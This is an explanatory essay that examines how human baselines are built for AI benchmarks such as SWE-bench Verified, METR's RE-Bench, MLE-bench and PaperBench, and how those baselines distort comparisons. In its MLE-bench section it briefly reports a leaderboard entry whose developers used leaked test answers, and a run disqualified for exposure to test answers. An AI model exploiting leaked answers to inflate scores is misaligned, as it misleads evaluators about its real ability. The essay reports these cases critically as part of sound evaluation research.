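OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* asked these reviewers how long each issue would take an experienced engineer who had had "a few hours to familiarize themselves with the codebase". The reviewers chose between under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and more than four hours. Their estimates therefore describe an imaginary engineer with more context than METR's contractors and much less than a maintainer. Later descriptions are less precise. METR has called this person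 "familiar with the codebase", and in one place Kwa and colleagues write that the estimates are meant to represent a high-context maintainer's time.

A few hours may not be enough to become familiar with a codebase. *GazePrinter* (2026), which presents a tool that shows newcomers where experts look in unfamiliar code, asked programmers how long they need to understand a new codebase. Eight said minutes, fourteen said hours, eight said days and four said weeks. Most of them were novices and half didn't specify the size of the codebase, so the answers mainly show that "a few hours" is a vague measure of familiarity.

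The reviewers also knew the answers, since they were instructed to study the accepted solution before answering the question about time. A bug usually looks easier once you have seen the fix, so this probably lowered their estimates.

By these estimates, 39% of the issues would take under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour, according to the research group Epoch AI. METR checked a few of the estimates with contractors. Four issues estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. METR had assumed 3.9 minutes for such issues, the geometric mean of 1 and 15. Two issues estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours, close to the two hours METR had assumed.

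The estimates were too low by a factor of about eight on the easiest issues and about right on the harder ones, although the check covered only six issues. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests this is because the estimates leave out the time needed to learn the codebase, which is a large part of a short task but a small part of a long one.

Leaving out the time needed to gain context distorts the trend as well as individual horizons, because it shortens the time estimates for easy tasks by the largest proportion, and those tasks determine the horizons of weak models. One version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes on METR's tasks and 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizons on the same two sets were 39 and 51 minutes. Progress looks faster on SWE-bench Verified, where horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the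 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Other differences between the two sets of tasks may account for some of this.

OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores because they increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. The problem with the time estimates would remain even if no model had seen the issues.

### Whether newcomers are the right comparison

METR treats its human task times as those of a new hire or freelancer. It says they probably overestimate how long an expert needs, because professionals have more context in their day-to-day jobs. An eight-hour horizon therefore wouldn't mean that AI can do eight hours of an established employee's work.

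Some critics think this concession is too small. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats the repository experiment as near-proof that METR's human times are inflated, possibly by a lot. Witkin argues that if a better-placed engineer could do a five-hour task in one hour, the five-hour figure misleads people about how far AI can replace engineers. *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* makes a related objection to the tasks themselves, which are designed to need little context. It argues that this design is fair to both humans and AI, but that most software work needs a lot of context. It proposes a benchmark that would preferably use realistic tasks and people who already know the context.

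Both objections hold for replacing established staff, but they matter less for someone choosing between an agent and a freelancer, who would also start with no context. Witkin also expects experts to shorten long tasks more than short ones, which would make AI progress look slower. The limited evidence on context suggests the opposite. The contractors' disadvantage in METR's repository looks more like a fixed amount of extra time than a fixed ratio, and on SWE-bench Verified the time estimates fell furthest short on the easiest issues. But neither source includes a task longer than a few hours, so Witkin could still be right about the longest ones.

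Albanie, commenting on the METR paper, draws the opposite conclusion from the same experiment, attributing most of the gap, which Albanie rounds to ten times, to onboarding that maintainers have already had. Albanie argues that agents read far faster than people but lack context that a new employee gets, such as chat threads, emails, plans and the history of earlier work. With that context, agents should gain at least most of the benefit that people get. Since many valuable long tasks depend on context, a trend based on self-contained tasks would then understate what agents can do.

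The main question is whether agents lack context or lack the ability to use it. The evidence in METR's paper favours the second explanation, at least for models of that period. In the repository experiment, models had access to the code and still struggled with it. In another task, agents guessed how a piece of software worked and opened the supplied documentation only after an error. Horizons have grown quickly since Albanie wrote, but that growth can't show whether Albanie was right, because it has come mostly on self-contained tasks, where there is little extra context to supply.

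*SWE Context Bench* (2026) tests the effect of familiarity more directly. It gives agents access to related issues already solved in the same repository, then compares their accuracy, speed and cost with those of agents without that access. A record of past fixes covers only part of what a maintainer knows, because it doesn't include the organisation's priorities.

Supplying context also takes people's time. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed coding-agent users, and 21% of the 67 substantive answers about what took time mentioned prompting, steering and managing context. Elsewhere in the survey, 36% of one group of answers described using agents in an unfamiliar codebase, language or area. One person had fixed a bug in a system "despite having no prior knowledge of that codebase".

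The early evidence was less encouraging for people who already know the code. METR (2026) reports that in its early 2025 trial, experienced developers took 19% longer on their own open-source projects when they were allowed to use AI tools. METR now thinks newer tools probably do speed up such developers, but its later data are too unreliable to show by how much. If agents help newcomers more than maintainers, the gap between the two groups will shrink, and the ratio of 5 to 18 from METR's repository may already be out of date for contractors who work with AI.

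## Experts with eight hours: RE-Bench

On HCAST, METR told each baseliner what score to reach and recorded how long it took. On RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that METR also uses, baseliners were told to score as high as they could in eight hours, and METR uses the score they reached as its human figure.

The reason is probably that the tasks have no clear end point, unlike fixing a bug. Someone speeding up a slow program, for example, can spend another hour making it slightly faster. If such a task had a target score, the time people took to reach it would mostly depend on how ambitious the target was. A fixed time limit avoids this and gives even a poor attempt a score.

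The drawback is that somebody has to decide afterwards which scores count as a success. Tasks are also scored in different units, such as seconds and win rates, so averaging the scores requires a common scale. Readers can easily miss the difference between the two designs. On its results page, METR writes that baseliners are "asked to complete the tasks as quickly as possible", which describes HCAST but not RE-Bench.

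### The tasks and the people

Kwa and colleagues list the seven tasks:

| Task | The work | The score |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, without changing what it does | Time to process 1,000 data points |
| Optimize a Kernel | Write a GPU program that computes running totals of a function | Time on 100 billion inputs |
| Fix Embedding | Repair a language model whose word representations are scrambled | Prediction error on web text |
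| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to choose the best settings for a large one | Prediction error with the chosen settings, plus the error in forecasting it |
| Restricted Architecture MLM | Build a text-prediction model without certain standard operations, such as division | Prediction error on web text |
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Turn a small, old language model into a chatbot | Win rate against two other versions of GPT-2 |
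| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write prompts and software that help GPT-3.5 with programming contests | Share of 175 problems solved |

In Optimize LLM Foundry, a participant can change the script, run it and see immediately whether it got faster. Scaling Law Experiment more closely resembles a decision that AI companies face before an expensive training run. The large run would use $5 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, but the experiments have to stay below $10^{16}$, a fiftieth of that. Participants must choose settings for the large run without testing them and predict how well they will do. Agents don't see their score while working on this task.

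*Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for building engineering, lists RE-Bench's human baseline as "61 experts, 8 h each" in a survey of other benchmarks. The experts came from the same pool of contractors as HCAST's baseliners and had the same incentives but, unlike them, could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores. If each expert took one task, there were fewer than nine per task, so one unusually good or bad attempt could noticeably change the human score.

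### From scores to a pass mark

METR rates every RE-Bench task at eight hours, so its time-horizon curve needs only a pass or fail for each agent run. The pass mark on each task is the average score of the people who worked on it for seven to nine hours.

Suppose five experts work a full day on a task and score 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.5. The average is 0.5, so only two of the five reach the "expert" mark. An agent that scores 0.45 on every run beats three of the five experts, but its success rate is 0%. If it scored 0.55 every time, its success rate would be 100%.

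The top scorer has a large effect on the average. If that person had scored 3.0 instead of 1.5, the average would be 0.8 and nobody else would pass. With the median (0.3) as the mark, three of the five would pass in either case. The example is deliberately lopsided. If scores were spread evenly around the average, about half of the experts would pass. But some lopsidedness is likely on open-ended problems, where one good idea can raise a score more than hours of careful tuning.

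RE-Bench's average also includes people who made no progress, as long as they worked for about eight hours. It excludes anyone who stopped early, even if they did well. HCAST instead excludes anyone who failed, regardless of how long they worked.

The two rules can give the same work different lengths. Suppose the expert who scored 1.5 had passed 0.5 after three hours, and the one who scored 0.5 got there only at the end of the day. If 0.5 were an HCAST target, the task's length would be the geometric mean of the two successful times, $\sqrt{3 \times 8}$, or 4.9 hours. Under RE-Bench's rule, it is eight hours. HCAST's figure can hardly be the longer one, because it averages only the times of people who reached the mark, here within about eight hours. By HCAST's standard, RE-Bench's eight-hour label is therefore probably too long, which favors the models that pass. Neither figure reflects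 the three experts who needed more than a day.

Kwa and colleagues also fitted the curve to raw scores, without pass marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon rose to nearly two hours, compared with the 56 minutes that METR (2026) lists under the original method. They thought raw scores captured more information from RE-Bench, where a model can make real progress and still fail. They kept the pass marks because an average score of 50% is easier to reach than matching people half the time, so raw scores would overstate what recent models can do.

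### What eight hours hides

The pass mark depends on how long the experts work. Suppose the five experts work a second day and raise their scores to 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.8, for an average of 0.9. An agent that reaches 0.7 and then stops improving would always pass the one-day mark but never the two-day mark.

A short time limit suits an agent like that one. Agents took an early lead over people on RE-Bench, and Starace and colleagues saw the same pattern on PaperBench. This may be partly because people start slowly. Contractors in METR's repository experiment seemed to need roughly 80 minutes to get oriented. If RE-Bench's experts needed as long, getting oriented would take up a sixth of their eight hours, but only a twenty-fourth of a 32-hour week.

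A pass rate also can't show how far an agent exceeds the pass mark. Once a model passes nearly every time, as one did by early 2026, the rate can't show whether it would also beat experts who had a week.

### Pass rates on METR's tasks

In METR's original study, GPT-4o never passed a RE-Bench task, o1 passed 7% of the time and o3 40%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 58% of the time on HCAST but only 4% on RE-Bench. A Stanford lab's tabulation of METR's run logs, titled *RE-Bench*, gives later rates. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 97%, which fits one failure in 39 runs. GPT-5.3-Codex, which METR added to its results on the same day as Opus 4.6, passed 25%. The tabulation puts o3 at 19% rather than 40%, perhaps because it counts different runs, so its rates are only roughly comparable with the original ones.

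METR's current suite has five of the seven tasks. In a research note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) compares the two Opus models on four of them:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | 0% | 100% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 25% | 100% |
| Scaling Law Experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Fix Embedding | 50% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 already passed the fifth task every time. Of the other four, Opus 4.6 only ever failed Scaling Law Experiment, the task with the hidden score. That fits Kwa and colleagues' observation that earlier models often couldn't tell whether a solution was right without clear feedback, but one or two failures are very weak evidence.

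These few tasks had a large effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon. Instructions and solutions for about 15% of METR's suite are public, including all of its RE-Bench tasks. When METR left the public tasks out, the horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, and METR attributed almost all of the drop to RE-Bench. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5–10%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's preferred explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimising a metric, which RE-Bench tasks require, and that a few tasks can change a horizon substantially.

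METR gives less weight to tasks from families of similar tasks, which probably adds to this. The names in its task list suggest that each RE-Bench task is its own family and would therefore get full weight. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues removed RE-Bench as a robustness check and found their results largely unchanged, but most models at that time failed nearly all of it.

### What a score of 1.0 stands for

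Google DeepMind's safety assessments report RE-Bench results as a score instead of a pass rate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports a "human-normalised average score of 1.27" for the model in Deep Think mode, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind normalises scores against a human-written solution and takes the experts' results separately from the original study. A score of 1.04 is therefore slightly better than one strong human solution, and the average expert could score above or below that.

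METR's logs have Gemini 3 Pro passing only 35% of the time. The two results differ in almost every part of the comparison:

| | METR's pass rate | Google DeepMind's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human yardstick | Average of the experts who worked seven to nine hours | One human-written solution |
| Agent's result | Share of single runs that reach the mark | On most tasks, the best of 16 two-hour runs |
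| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | 1.04 |

The rule for combining runs probably matters most. Google DeepMind ran each task 24 times, repeatedly drew random samples of 16 runs and took the best score in each sample. Imagine an agent that scores 1.2 in three of its 24 runs and 0.3 in the other 21. Its average is 0.41, and with a pass mark of 0.5 its pass rate is 12.5%. But a sample of 16 contains at least one of the good runs with probability

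$$1 - \left(\tfrac{21}{24}\right)^{16} \approx 0.88,$$

so the best score in a sample averages 1.09. The same agent fails seven times out of eight by one rule and beats the reference solution by the other.

Taking the best run is reasonable when the agent can measure its own score, because a company could do the same in practice. For Scaling Law Experiment, where the score is hidden, Google DeepMind takes the average instead. But 16 runs of two hours add up to 32 hours, four times as long as each expert had. An expert also can't make 16 fresh attempts at one problem, so the nearest human equivalent would be the best of several experts. In the invented group of five, that would raise the human score from 0.5 to 1.5.

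Even "double the human score" needs checking. Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored double the human-normalised baseline on Optimize LLM Foundry, where it cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds, so the model's script is twice as fast. But RE-Bench scores this task on the logarithm of the time, and if the original script counts as 0 and the reference solution as 1, the model's score is

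$$\frac{\ln(300/47)}{\ln(300/94)} = \frac{1.85}{1.16} \approx 1.6.$$

The model is well ahead of the reference solution on either reading. If its average covers the same five tasks as Gemini 3 Pro's, it averages between 1.1 and 1.2 on the other four. Google DeepMind still places 1.27 below its alert threshold. That is defensible, since the company is watching for the ability to automate a whole research team, which is far more than producing one good solution to each of a few day-long problems.

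Google DeepMind's five tasks include only three of METR's five, because Google DeepMind leaves out the chatbot and Rust tasks, which need internet access, and METR's suite has both. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), which tests a way of publishing research for AI agents to build on, also uses five of the seven tasks. It leaves out Optimize LLM Foundry and Scaling Law Experiment for lack of suitable records of earlier agents' attempts. It lists a starting score and a reference score for each task, so a reader can interpret a given result. Summaries in other papers tend to omit these scores. The survey by Jiang and colleagues gives RE-Bench's metric as "normalized score" beside the 61 experts, so a reader could easily mistake 1.0 for those experts' average.

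## Past Kaggle competitors: MLE-bench

MLE-bench has a far larger reference group than RE-Bench and paid nobody, because its human results come from contests that had already ended.

In a Kaggle contest, an organiser posts a dataset and something to predict, and anyone may enter. In one contest, teams had to tell icebergs from ships in satellite radar images. Teams submit their predictions, Kaggle scores them against hidden answers, and a leaderboard ranks the teams. The top teams receive bronze, silver or gold medals, and many contests also pay prizes.

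Chan and colleagues began with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those run by Kaggle's users, which Kaggle vets less closely, and went through the remaining 586 by hand. They kept 75, which had offered an average of about $26,000 in prizes. For each, they stored the description, the data, a scoring program and a copy of the final leaderboard.

An agent gets a competition's description and data, and has up to 24 hours to submit a file of predictions. It must train a model to make the predictions and may not fill in answers from its own knowledge. The scoring program grades the file, finds the rank its score would have earned on the stored leaderboard, and awards the matching medal. Kaggle has a public leaderboard, which entrants see during a competition, and a private one, which decides the final result. MLE-bench uses the private one because some entrants had tuned their predictions too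 closely to the public one.

### What a bronze medal is worth

The rank needed for a medal depends on how many teams entered.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus one for every 500 entered |

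The top 100 teams make up 40% of a field of 250 but only 10% of a field of 999. A team that wins bronze has therefore beaten about 60% of the teams in a small contest, about 90% in a large one, and somewhere in between in a medium-sized one.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) tests agents on ten of the competitions and lists field sizes and gold ranks for some of them. The bronze ranks follow from the rules above.

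| Contest | Teams | Last bronze rank | Last gold rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting insults in online comments | 50 | 20 (top 40%) | 5 (top 10%) |
| Cleaning up scanned documents | 162 | 64 (top 40%) | 10 (top 6%) |
| Predicting which requests for a free pizza succeed | 462 | 100 (top 22%) | 10 (top 2%) |
| Tabular Playground, May 2022 | 1,152 | 115 (top 10%) | 12 (top 1%) |
| Telling icebergs from ships | 3,330 | 333 (top 10%) | 16 (top 0.5%) |

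Winning gold in a contest with 50 teams requires the same percentile as winning bronze in one with 1,152. Chan and colleagues write that the rules adjust for the number of teams so that a medal always reflects a similar level of achievement. That may be roughly right if large contests attract more casual entrants, but the percentiles alone aren't enough to establish it.

In some contests, tiny score differences also decide the medals. The notes Chan and colleagues publish with the benchmark list three competitions where the top score is barely better than the median, including the one from May 2022. In those contests, a small improvement can move an agent from the middle of the field to a medal.

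### Who the competitors were

A Kaggle leaderboard lists teams and scores, but not how many hours each team worked or how experienced its members were. Entrants weren't selected for skill, and some probably submitted one rough file while others worked on the problem until the last day.

Suppose a contest has 1,000 teams, and 700 of them submitted once without much effort. The team in 100th place wins bronze and has beaten 90% of the field, but only two thirds of the 300 teams that really tried. MLE-bench doesn't correct for this. Counting medals instead of places above the median does help, because casual entrants lower the median much more than they lower the bronze cutoff. In a field of 250 to 999 teams, bronze always goes to the top 100, so casual entrants don't move the cutoff at all.

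The entrants are also teams of one or more people, and Kaggle lets teams merge during a contest. A bronze-medal score can therefore come from several people's pooled models, so it doesn't necessarily show what one engineer can do.

MLE-bench awards medals even for contests in which Kaggle gave none. People in those contests had less reason to try for a high rank, so a bronze medal in them is probably easier to earn.

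The choice of contests matters at least as much as who entered them. Weco AI reported that AIDE, its software for Kaggle-style work, beat more than half of the human competitors on a set of contests the company had chosen. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time of Weco's report would have beaten the median competitor in only about 10% of the MLE-bench contests.

The contrast is even sharper in medical imaging. R&D-Agent, another software package, won medals in 35% of MLE-bench's competitions running on OpenAI's GPT-5. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2026) tested the same package and two others on medical-imaging challenges, with GPT-5 among the models. Most submissions ranked in the 0th percentile against the human experts, at or near the bottom. The entrants in these challenges were probably more specialised, and the problems needed knowledge that the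 agents lacked.

### Time, feedback and hardware

Kaggle competitors often have weeks or months, while agents in MLE-bench's standard set-up have a day. To test the effect of the time limit, Chan and colleagues ran GPT-4o for 100 hours instead of 24, and its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. Most of its medals came in the first few hours, and the total sometimes fell later because the agent had replaced a good solution with a worse one that it wrongly identified as its best.

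Newer agents also win many of their medals early. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports that its agent won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions within four hours and in 54 within 24 hours. A competition counted if any of three runs won a medal.

Calendar time also overstates the human advantage. Someone with a job who enters a three-month contest may spend anywhere from four to 40 evenings on it. Nobody recorded the hours, so a medal can't be converted into human working time the way METR's task lengths can.

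The human teams also had the advantage of more feedback. Kaggle often lets entrants submit up to five times a day and shows them a public score each time, so in a two-month contest a team could test 300 versions of its solution. An agent on MLE-bench can only check that its file has the right format, so it has to estimate its score by testing on training data it has set aside.

Hardware seems to matter little, at least for the older models. Kaggle offers its users a free graphics processor (GPU) with 16 GB of memory, and many have their own machines. The agents had a 24 GB GPU. GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of competitions with no GPU, 8.7% with one and 10.2% with two, and these differences are within the noise.

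### Different test data

Kaggle often keeps a contest's test answers secret after the contest ends. For those contests, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually 10% of it. Agents therefore train on somewhat less data than the original teams, and the benchmark scores them on different examples.

MLE-bench checks that the sample submission supplied with each contest scores about the same on the old and new test sets, and that gold-medal solutions get scores consistent with the human leaderboard. It expects agents' scores to be comparable with human ones, "especially on average".

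The qualification is needed because some of the new test sets are small. The iceberg contest originally had about 8,400 test images and now has about 320. The test set for a contest about finding ink in ancient scrolls is a single sample. Small test sets make scores noisier, and the effect on medal counts doesn't always average out. An agent that usually scores just above the bronze cutoff loses some medals by chance, while one that usually scores well below it can only gain them.

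Some of the new test sets are also faulty. According to the benchmark's notes, files in four competitions reveal the answers or nearly do. In the pizza contest, for example, one data field names the person who gave the pizza, which shows that the request succeeded. The lowest-ranked gold-medal team there scored 0.979, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, so some human entrants may have found the leak too. An agent that exploited all four leaks could gain up to 5.3 percentage points. The developers have postponed the repairs until a second version to keep existing results comparable, and they ask new entrants to include the faulty competitions until then.

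### Newer methods

An agent can use methods that didn't exist when the human teams competed. Two of the contests, on recognising whales and birds from sound recordings, date from 2013. An agent working on them now can download a neural network already trained on a huge collection of other data. The agent's rank compares it with the engineers of 2013, and a good engineer today would also beat many of them.

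Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They rate difficulty for a present-day engineer, which helps with interpreting the results but does not change the medal thresholds.

MLE-bench also plots medals against the date of each competition. The models won medals in contests from 2013 to 2022 and struggled with more recent ones. Newer methods may make old contests easier, but recent contests are also often harder, as Chan and colleagues point out, and older ones have had longer to appear in training data. The plot therefore can't show how much the newer methods contribute. Measuring that would mean giving old contests to present-day engineers with current tools, and MLE-bench would then lose its main attraction, a free human baseline.

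### Solutions published online

After a contest, the winners often explain publicly how they won, and much of the code is there for anyone to copy. A model may have read all of it in training. Chan and colleagues forbid agents to look up solutions and made three checks for subtler kinds of copying:

- **Copied code.** A plagiarism detector compared the submissions of medal-winning agents with the 50 leading public notebooks (shared files of code) for each contest. None passed the 60% similarity that would trigger a closer look.
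- **Familiarity.** They measured how predictable GPT-4o's underlying model found each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. If it had memorised the winning approaches, it should do better on the contests it knew best. They found no such relationship.
- **Disguised descriptions.** They rewrote all 75 descriptions to remove Kaggle's name, the contest's name and anything else that wasn't needed. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of competitions with the original text and 8.4% with the disguised text.

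The last result is reassuring but imprecise. The standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the data are compatible with a true drop of up to about 2.4 points, more than a quarter of the model's score. Disguising a contest's description also leaves its data files unchanged, and a model might recognise the contest from those.

More importantly, all three checks cover models from 2024. Chan and colleagues say they can make no guarantees about later ones, and more recent evidence suggests the risk is real. In *Humanize MLE Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disqualified one run of ScienceFlow's agent on a contest about answering questions in Hindi and Tamil, because a model it had used had already been exposed to the test answers. The agent had copied no code, so a plagiarism detector would have missed this.

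### What a medal rate means

MLE-bench's headline figure is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. It is easy to misread, because no human has a comparable figure.

Chan and colleagues call the metric challenging and point out that, as of October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But those nine chose their competitions, and they may have entered many more in which they won nothing. Their career medal counts don't show what percentage of 75 competitions chosen by somebody else they would have won medals in.

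A more useful comparison is a team drawn at random from each leaderboard. Its chance of a medal is the share of teams that get one, which is between 10% and 40%. The average is 26% for the eight competitions listed in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*. Ten of the 17 leaderboards used in *MLE-World* (2026) have more than 1,000 teams, so the average there is at most about 22%.

In 2024, the best agent in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, won medals in 16.9% of competitions, or 34.1% if the best of eight attempts counts. The 16.9% rate is roughly what one would expect from a random entrant, but the model beat the median team in only 29.4% of its attempts, compared with 50% for a random entrant. The medal rate alone doesn't show that the model did very well in some contests and failed in many others, sometimes without submitting a valid file.

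The study also compares o1-preview with Kaggle Grandmasters, a title that requires five gold medals. The model averaged seven golds across the 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues add three caveats: some of the chosen contests never gave medals, the data and grading differ slightly from the originals, and the model often had newer technology than the human entrants. The model also had 75 chances to win gold. A random team would win gold in about 5% of contests like the eight in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, or nearly four golds in 75 tries. Those eight include several small fields, where gold is easier, so the figure for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Seven golds is still better than chance, but it is much weaker evidence of Grandmaster skill than it sounds.

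*MLE-World* argues for replacing medal rates with the average percentile, which gives credit for every place gained. In its tests, one agent won gold twice as often as another (11.8% against 5.9%) but had an average percentile 10.4 points lower. One contest produced 17 of the experiment's 31 golds.

### The best results of 2026

The 16.9% figure is now out of date. Famou-Agent 2.0, running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, is reported to have scored 64.4% in February 2026, and *ScienceFlow* lists the same score. The date is doubtful, because in April 2026 the benchmark's official leaderboard still listed Famou-Agent 2.0 at 59.6%, from a December 2025 entry that used an older Google model.

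Disarray, a combination of four models, topped that leaderboard with 77.8%. Its entry is marked because its developers reported using leaked test answers. The four known leaks could account for at most 5.3 points, so Disarray might have led without them, but the table doesn't show how much they raised its score. The best unmarked score was 61.3%, shared by two systems.

Later systems have passed all the unmarked results. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) reports 64.9% in 12 hours, and *ScienceFlow* reports 70.2% in 24. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.7% in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, each from a single run. The highest figure is 80.0%, from *Praxist* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026). It isn't comparable with the others, because it counts each competition's highest-scoring valid attempt after grading, while a Kaggle team has to choose its final entry before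 seeing the private scores. *Praxist* itself advises against comparing its figures with the public leaderboard.

| Source | Medal rate | Time per competition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | 16.9% | 24 hours | Average of 16 runs |
| *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* | 64.9% | 12 hours | Not stated here |
| *ScienceFlow* | 70.2% | 24 hours | Average of three runs |
| Chen and colleagues | 76.0% | 48 hours | One run |
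| *Humanize MLE Agents* | 78.2% | 6 hours | Average of three runs |
| *Praxist* | 80.0% | 24 hours, 36 for five competitions | Best graded attempt |

The best comparable result is the 78.2% in *Humanize MLE Agents*, published in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took turns on the same files, each starting with no memory of earlier turns, and neither saw a test score. They had the same type of GPU as the agents in the original study but a quarter of the time. Opus 5 working alone for six hours reached 72.4%.

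The 78.2% is the best of six combinations the researchers tried, so it is probably partly due to luck. The same two models got 73.3% when GPT-5.6 Sol went first. Even that is far above the 40% that a random team could reach if every competition had a small field. The better combination also beat the median team in 90.7% of competitions, won gold in 53.8% and had an average percentile of 89, so its medals don't come from a few lucky contests, as o1-preview's partly did. It did worst on the 15 competitions that Chan and colleagues had rated hardest, with a medal rate of 62.2%.

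These agents outperform the great majority of the teams that originally entered these contests. This doesn't show how well they would do against people who enter Kaggle contests now. The most direct test would be to enter an agent in a contest that is still running. The agent and the human teams would then have the same test data and the same generation of tools, and no winning solution would exist online. It would still be unclear how hard the human teams had tried.

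## The best of three machine-learning PhDs: PaperBench

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues hired eight people, gave them nearly the same instructions as the agents and tracked their hours, which nobody did for the teams on a Kaggle leaderboard. That much control is expensive, and the human score comes from only three attempts, one on each of three papers.

### Rebuilding a paper

PaperBench contains 20 papers selected for special presentation at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. A candidate, whether an agent or a person, gets a paper and a list of clarifications from its authors, and has to write the code for the paper's experiments from scratch and run them. Candidates may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code or other replications. Starace and colleagues found ten violations in 646 agent runs and set those scores to zero.

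Every submission must include a script that carries out the whole replication. When the attempt ends, the researchers copy the submission to a fresh machine and run the script there, which makes it harder to earn marks by copying numbers from the paper. An AI judge using OpenAI's o3-mini then marks the submission against a rubric, a detailed list of requirements that one of the paper's authors helped to write. Candidates never see the rubric, so they have to infer from the paper what matters.

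Each requirement concerns code, execution or results. For a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget, a code requirement is that the candidate has written a program to make certain predictions. An execution requirement is that the candidate has run the method without one of its components in every setting. A results requirement is that the method does worse without that component, as the paper reported.

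The judge passes or fails each of the 8,316 requirements separately. The rubric groups them into a tree, and the score of each branch is the weighted average of the branches below it. Suppose a paper's main method has a weight of 3 and a side experiment a weight of 1. A submission that earns half the marks for the method and all the marks for the side experiment scores

$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 1}{3 + 1} = 62.5\%.$$

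The weights reflect how important a requirement is, not how hard it is to meet.

### Eight people, twelve attempts

The participants had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon. They passed a CV screen and then a technical test on machine learning and git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Starace and colleagues assigned them to the papers they felt most confident about replicating, while the agents attempted all 20.

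Eight people made twelve attempts, three independent ones at each of four papers. They worked part-time over a four-week window, each with one graphics processor, and could use AI assistants. Their timesheets included hours when experiments ran unattended overnight, so a total of 48 hours can include time when the participant was asleep.

After a week, the researchers graded the three attempts at each paper and extended only the best one. They call its score the "expert" score. One of the four extended attempts ended at 24 hours, so only three papers have a 48-hour result. These papers cover statistical inference, reinforcement learning and making language models follow their prompts more closely, and they account for 732 of the 8,316 requirements.

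"Best of three" slightly overstates what this procedure selects. The published score is the 48-hour score of whoever led after a week, which is probably somewhat lower than the best of three full attempts would have been. If the participants spread their 48 hours evenly over four weeks, the cut came at around hour 12, so someone who spent the first week reading and planning could have lost out to a faster starter.

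The best attempts averaged 41.4% overall, with 72.4% of the marks for code, 20.4% for execution and only 8.9% for results. In two days of tracked work, well-qualified people wrote most of the code for these papers but reproduced few of the results, so an agent that matched them would still be far from replicating a paper.

### Three scores that look comparable

Starace and colleagues report three scores that are often quoted together:

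| Score | Who | Papers | Time | Summary rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41.4% | Machine-learning PhDs | 3 | 48 hours | Best of three, chosen after a week |
| 26.6% | OpenAI's o1 | The same 3 | 36 hours | Average of three runs |
| 21.0% | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 20 | Up to 12 hours | Average of three runs |

The best agent score in the study's main set-up, 21.0%, isn't comparable with the human score of 41.4%, because the papers, the time allowed and the way scores were summarised all differ. A summary of the benchmark by the data company Snorkel AI compares the two and concludes that the human baseline "averaged roughly double the best agent's score", although the 41.4% isn't an average of the participants' scores.

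The choice of papers matters little for Claude, which averaged 19.4% on the three papers that people completed. But o1, in the same set-up, averaged 6.9% on those three and 13.2% on all 20. A comparison across different sets of papers can therefore be wrong by about a factor of two, and readers need the scores for each paper to detect the error.

The scores also depend on the software used to run the model. Both of those results come from a set-up that let a model stop whenever it judged the task finished, and o1 often stopped early. When the researchers removed that option and prompted the models to work in small steps, o1's score on all 20 papers rose to 24.4%, while Claude's fell to 16.1%. They used this set-up of o1 for the comparison with people.

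On the same three papers, then, the people scored 1.6 times as much as o1 instead of twice as much. But o1's 26.6% is still an average, while the people's score comes from their best attempts. In the published results of o1's 12-hour runs on these papers, the average is 20.0%, but the best run on each paper averages 25.6%. If the 36-hour runs varied about as much, o1's best of three would be between 32% and 34%, and the people would still be ahead by about a quarter.

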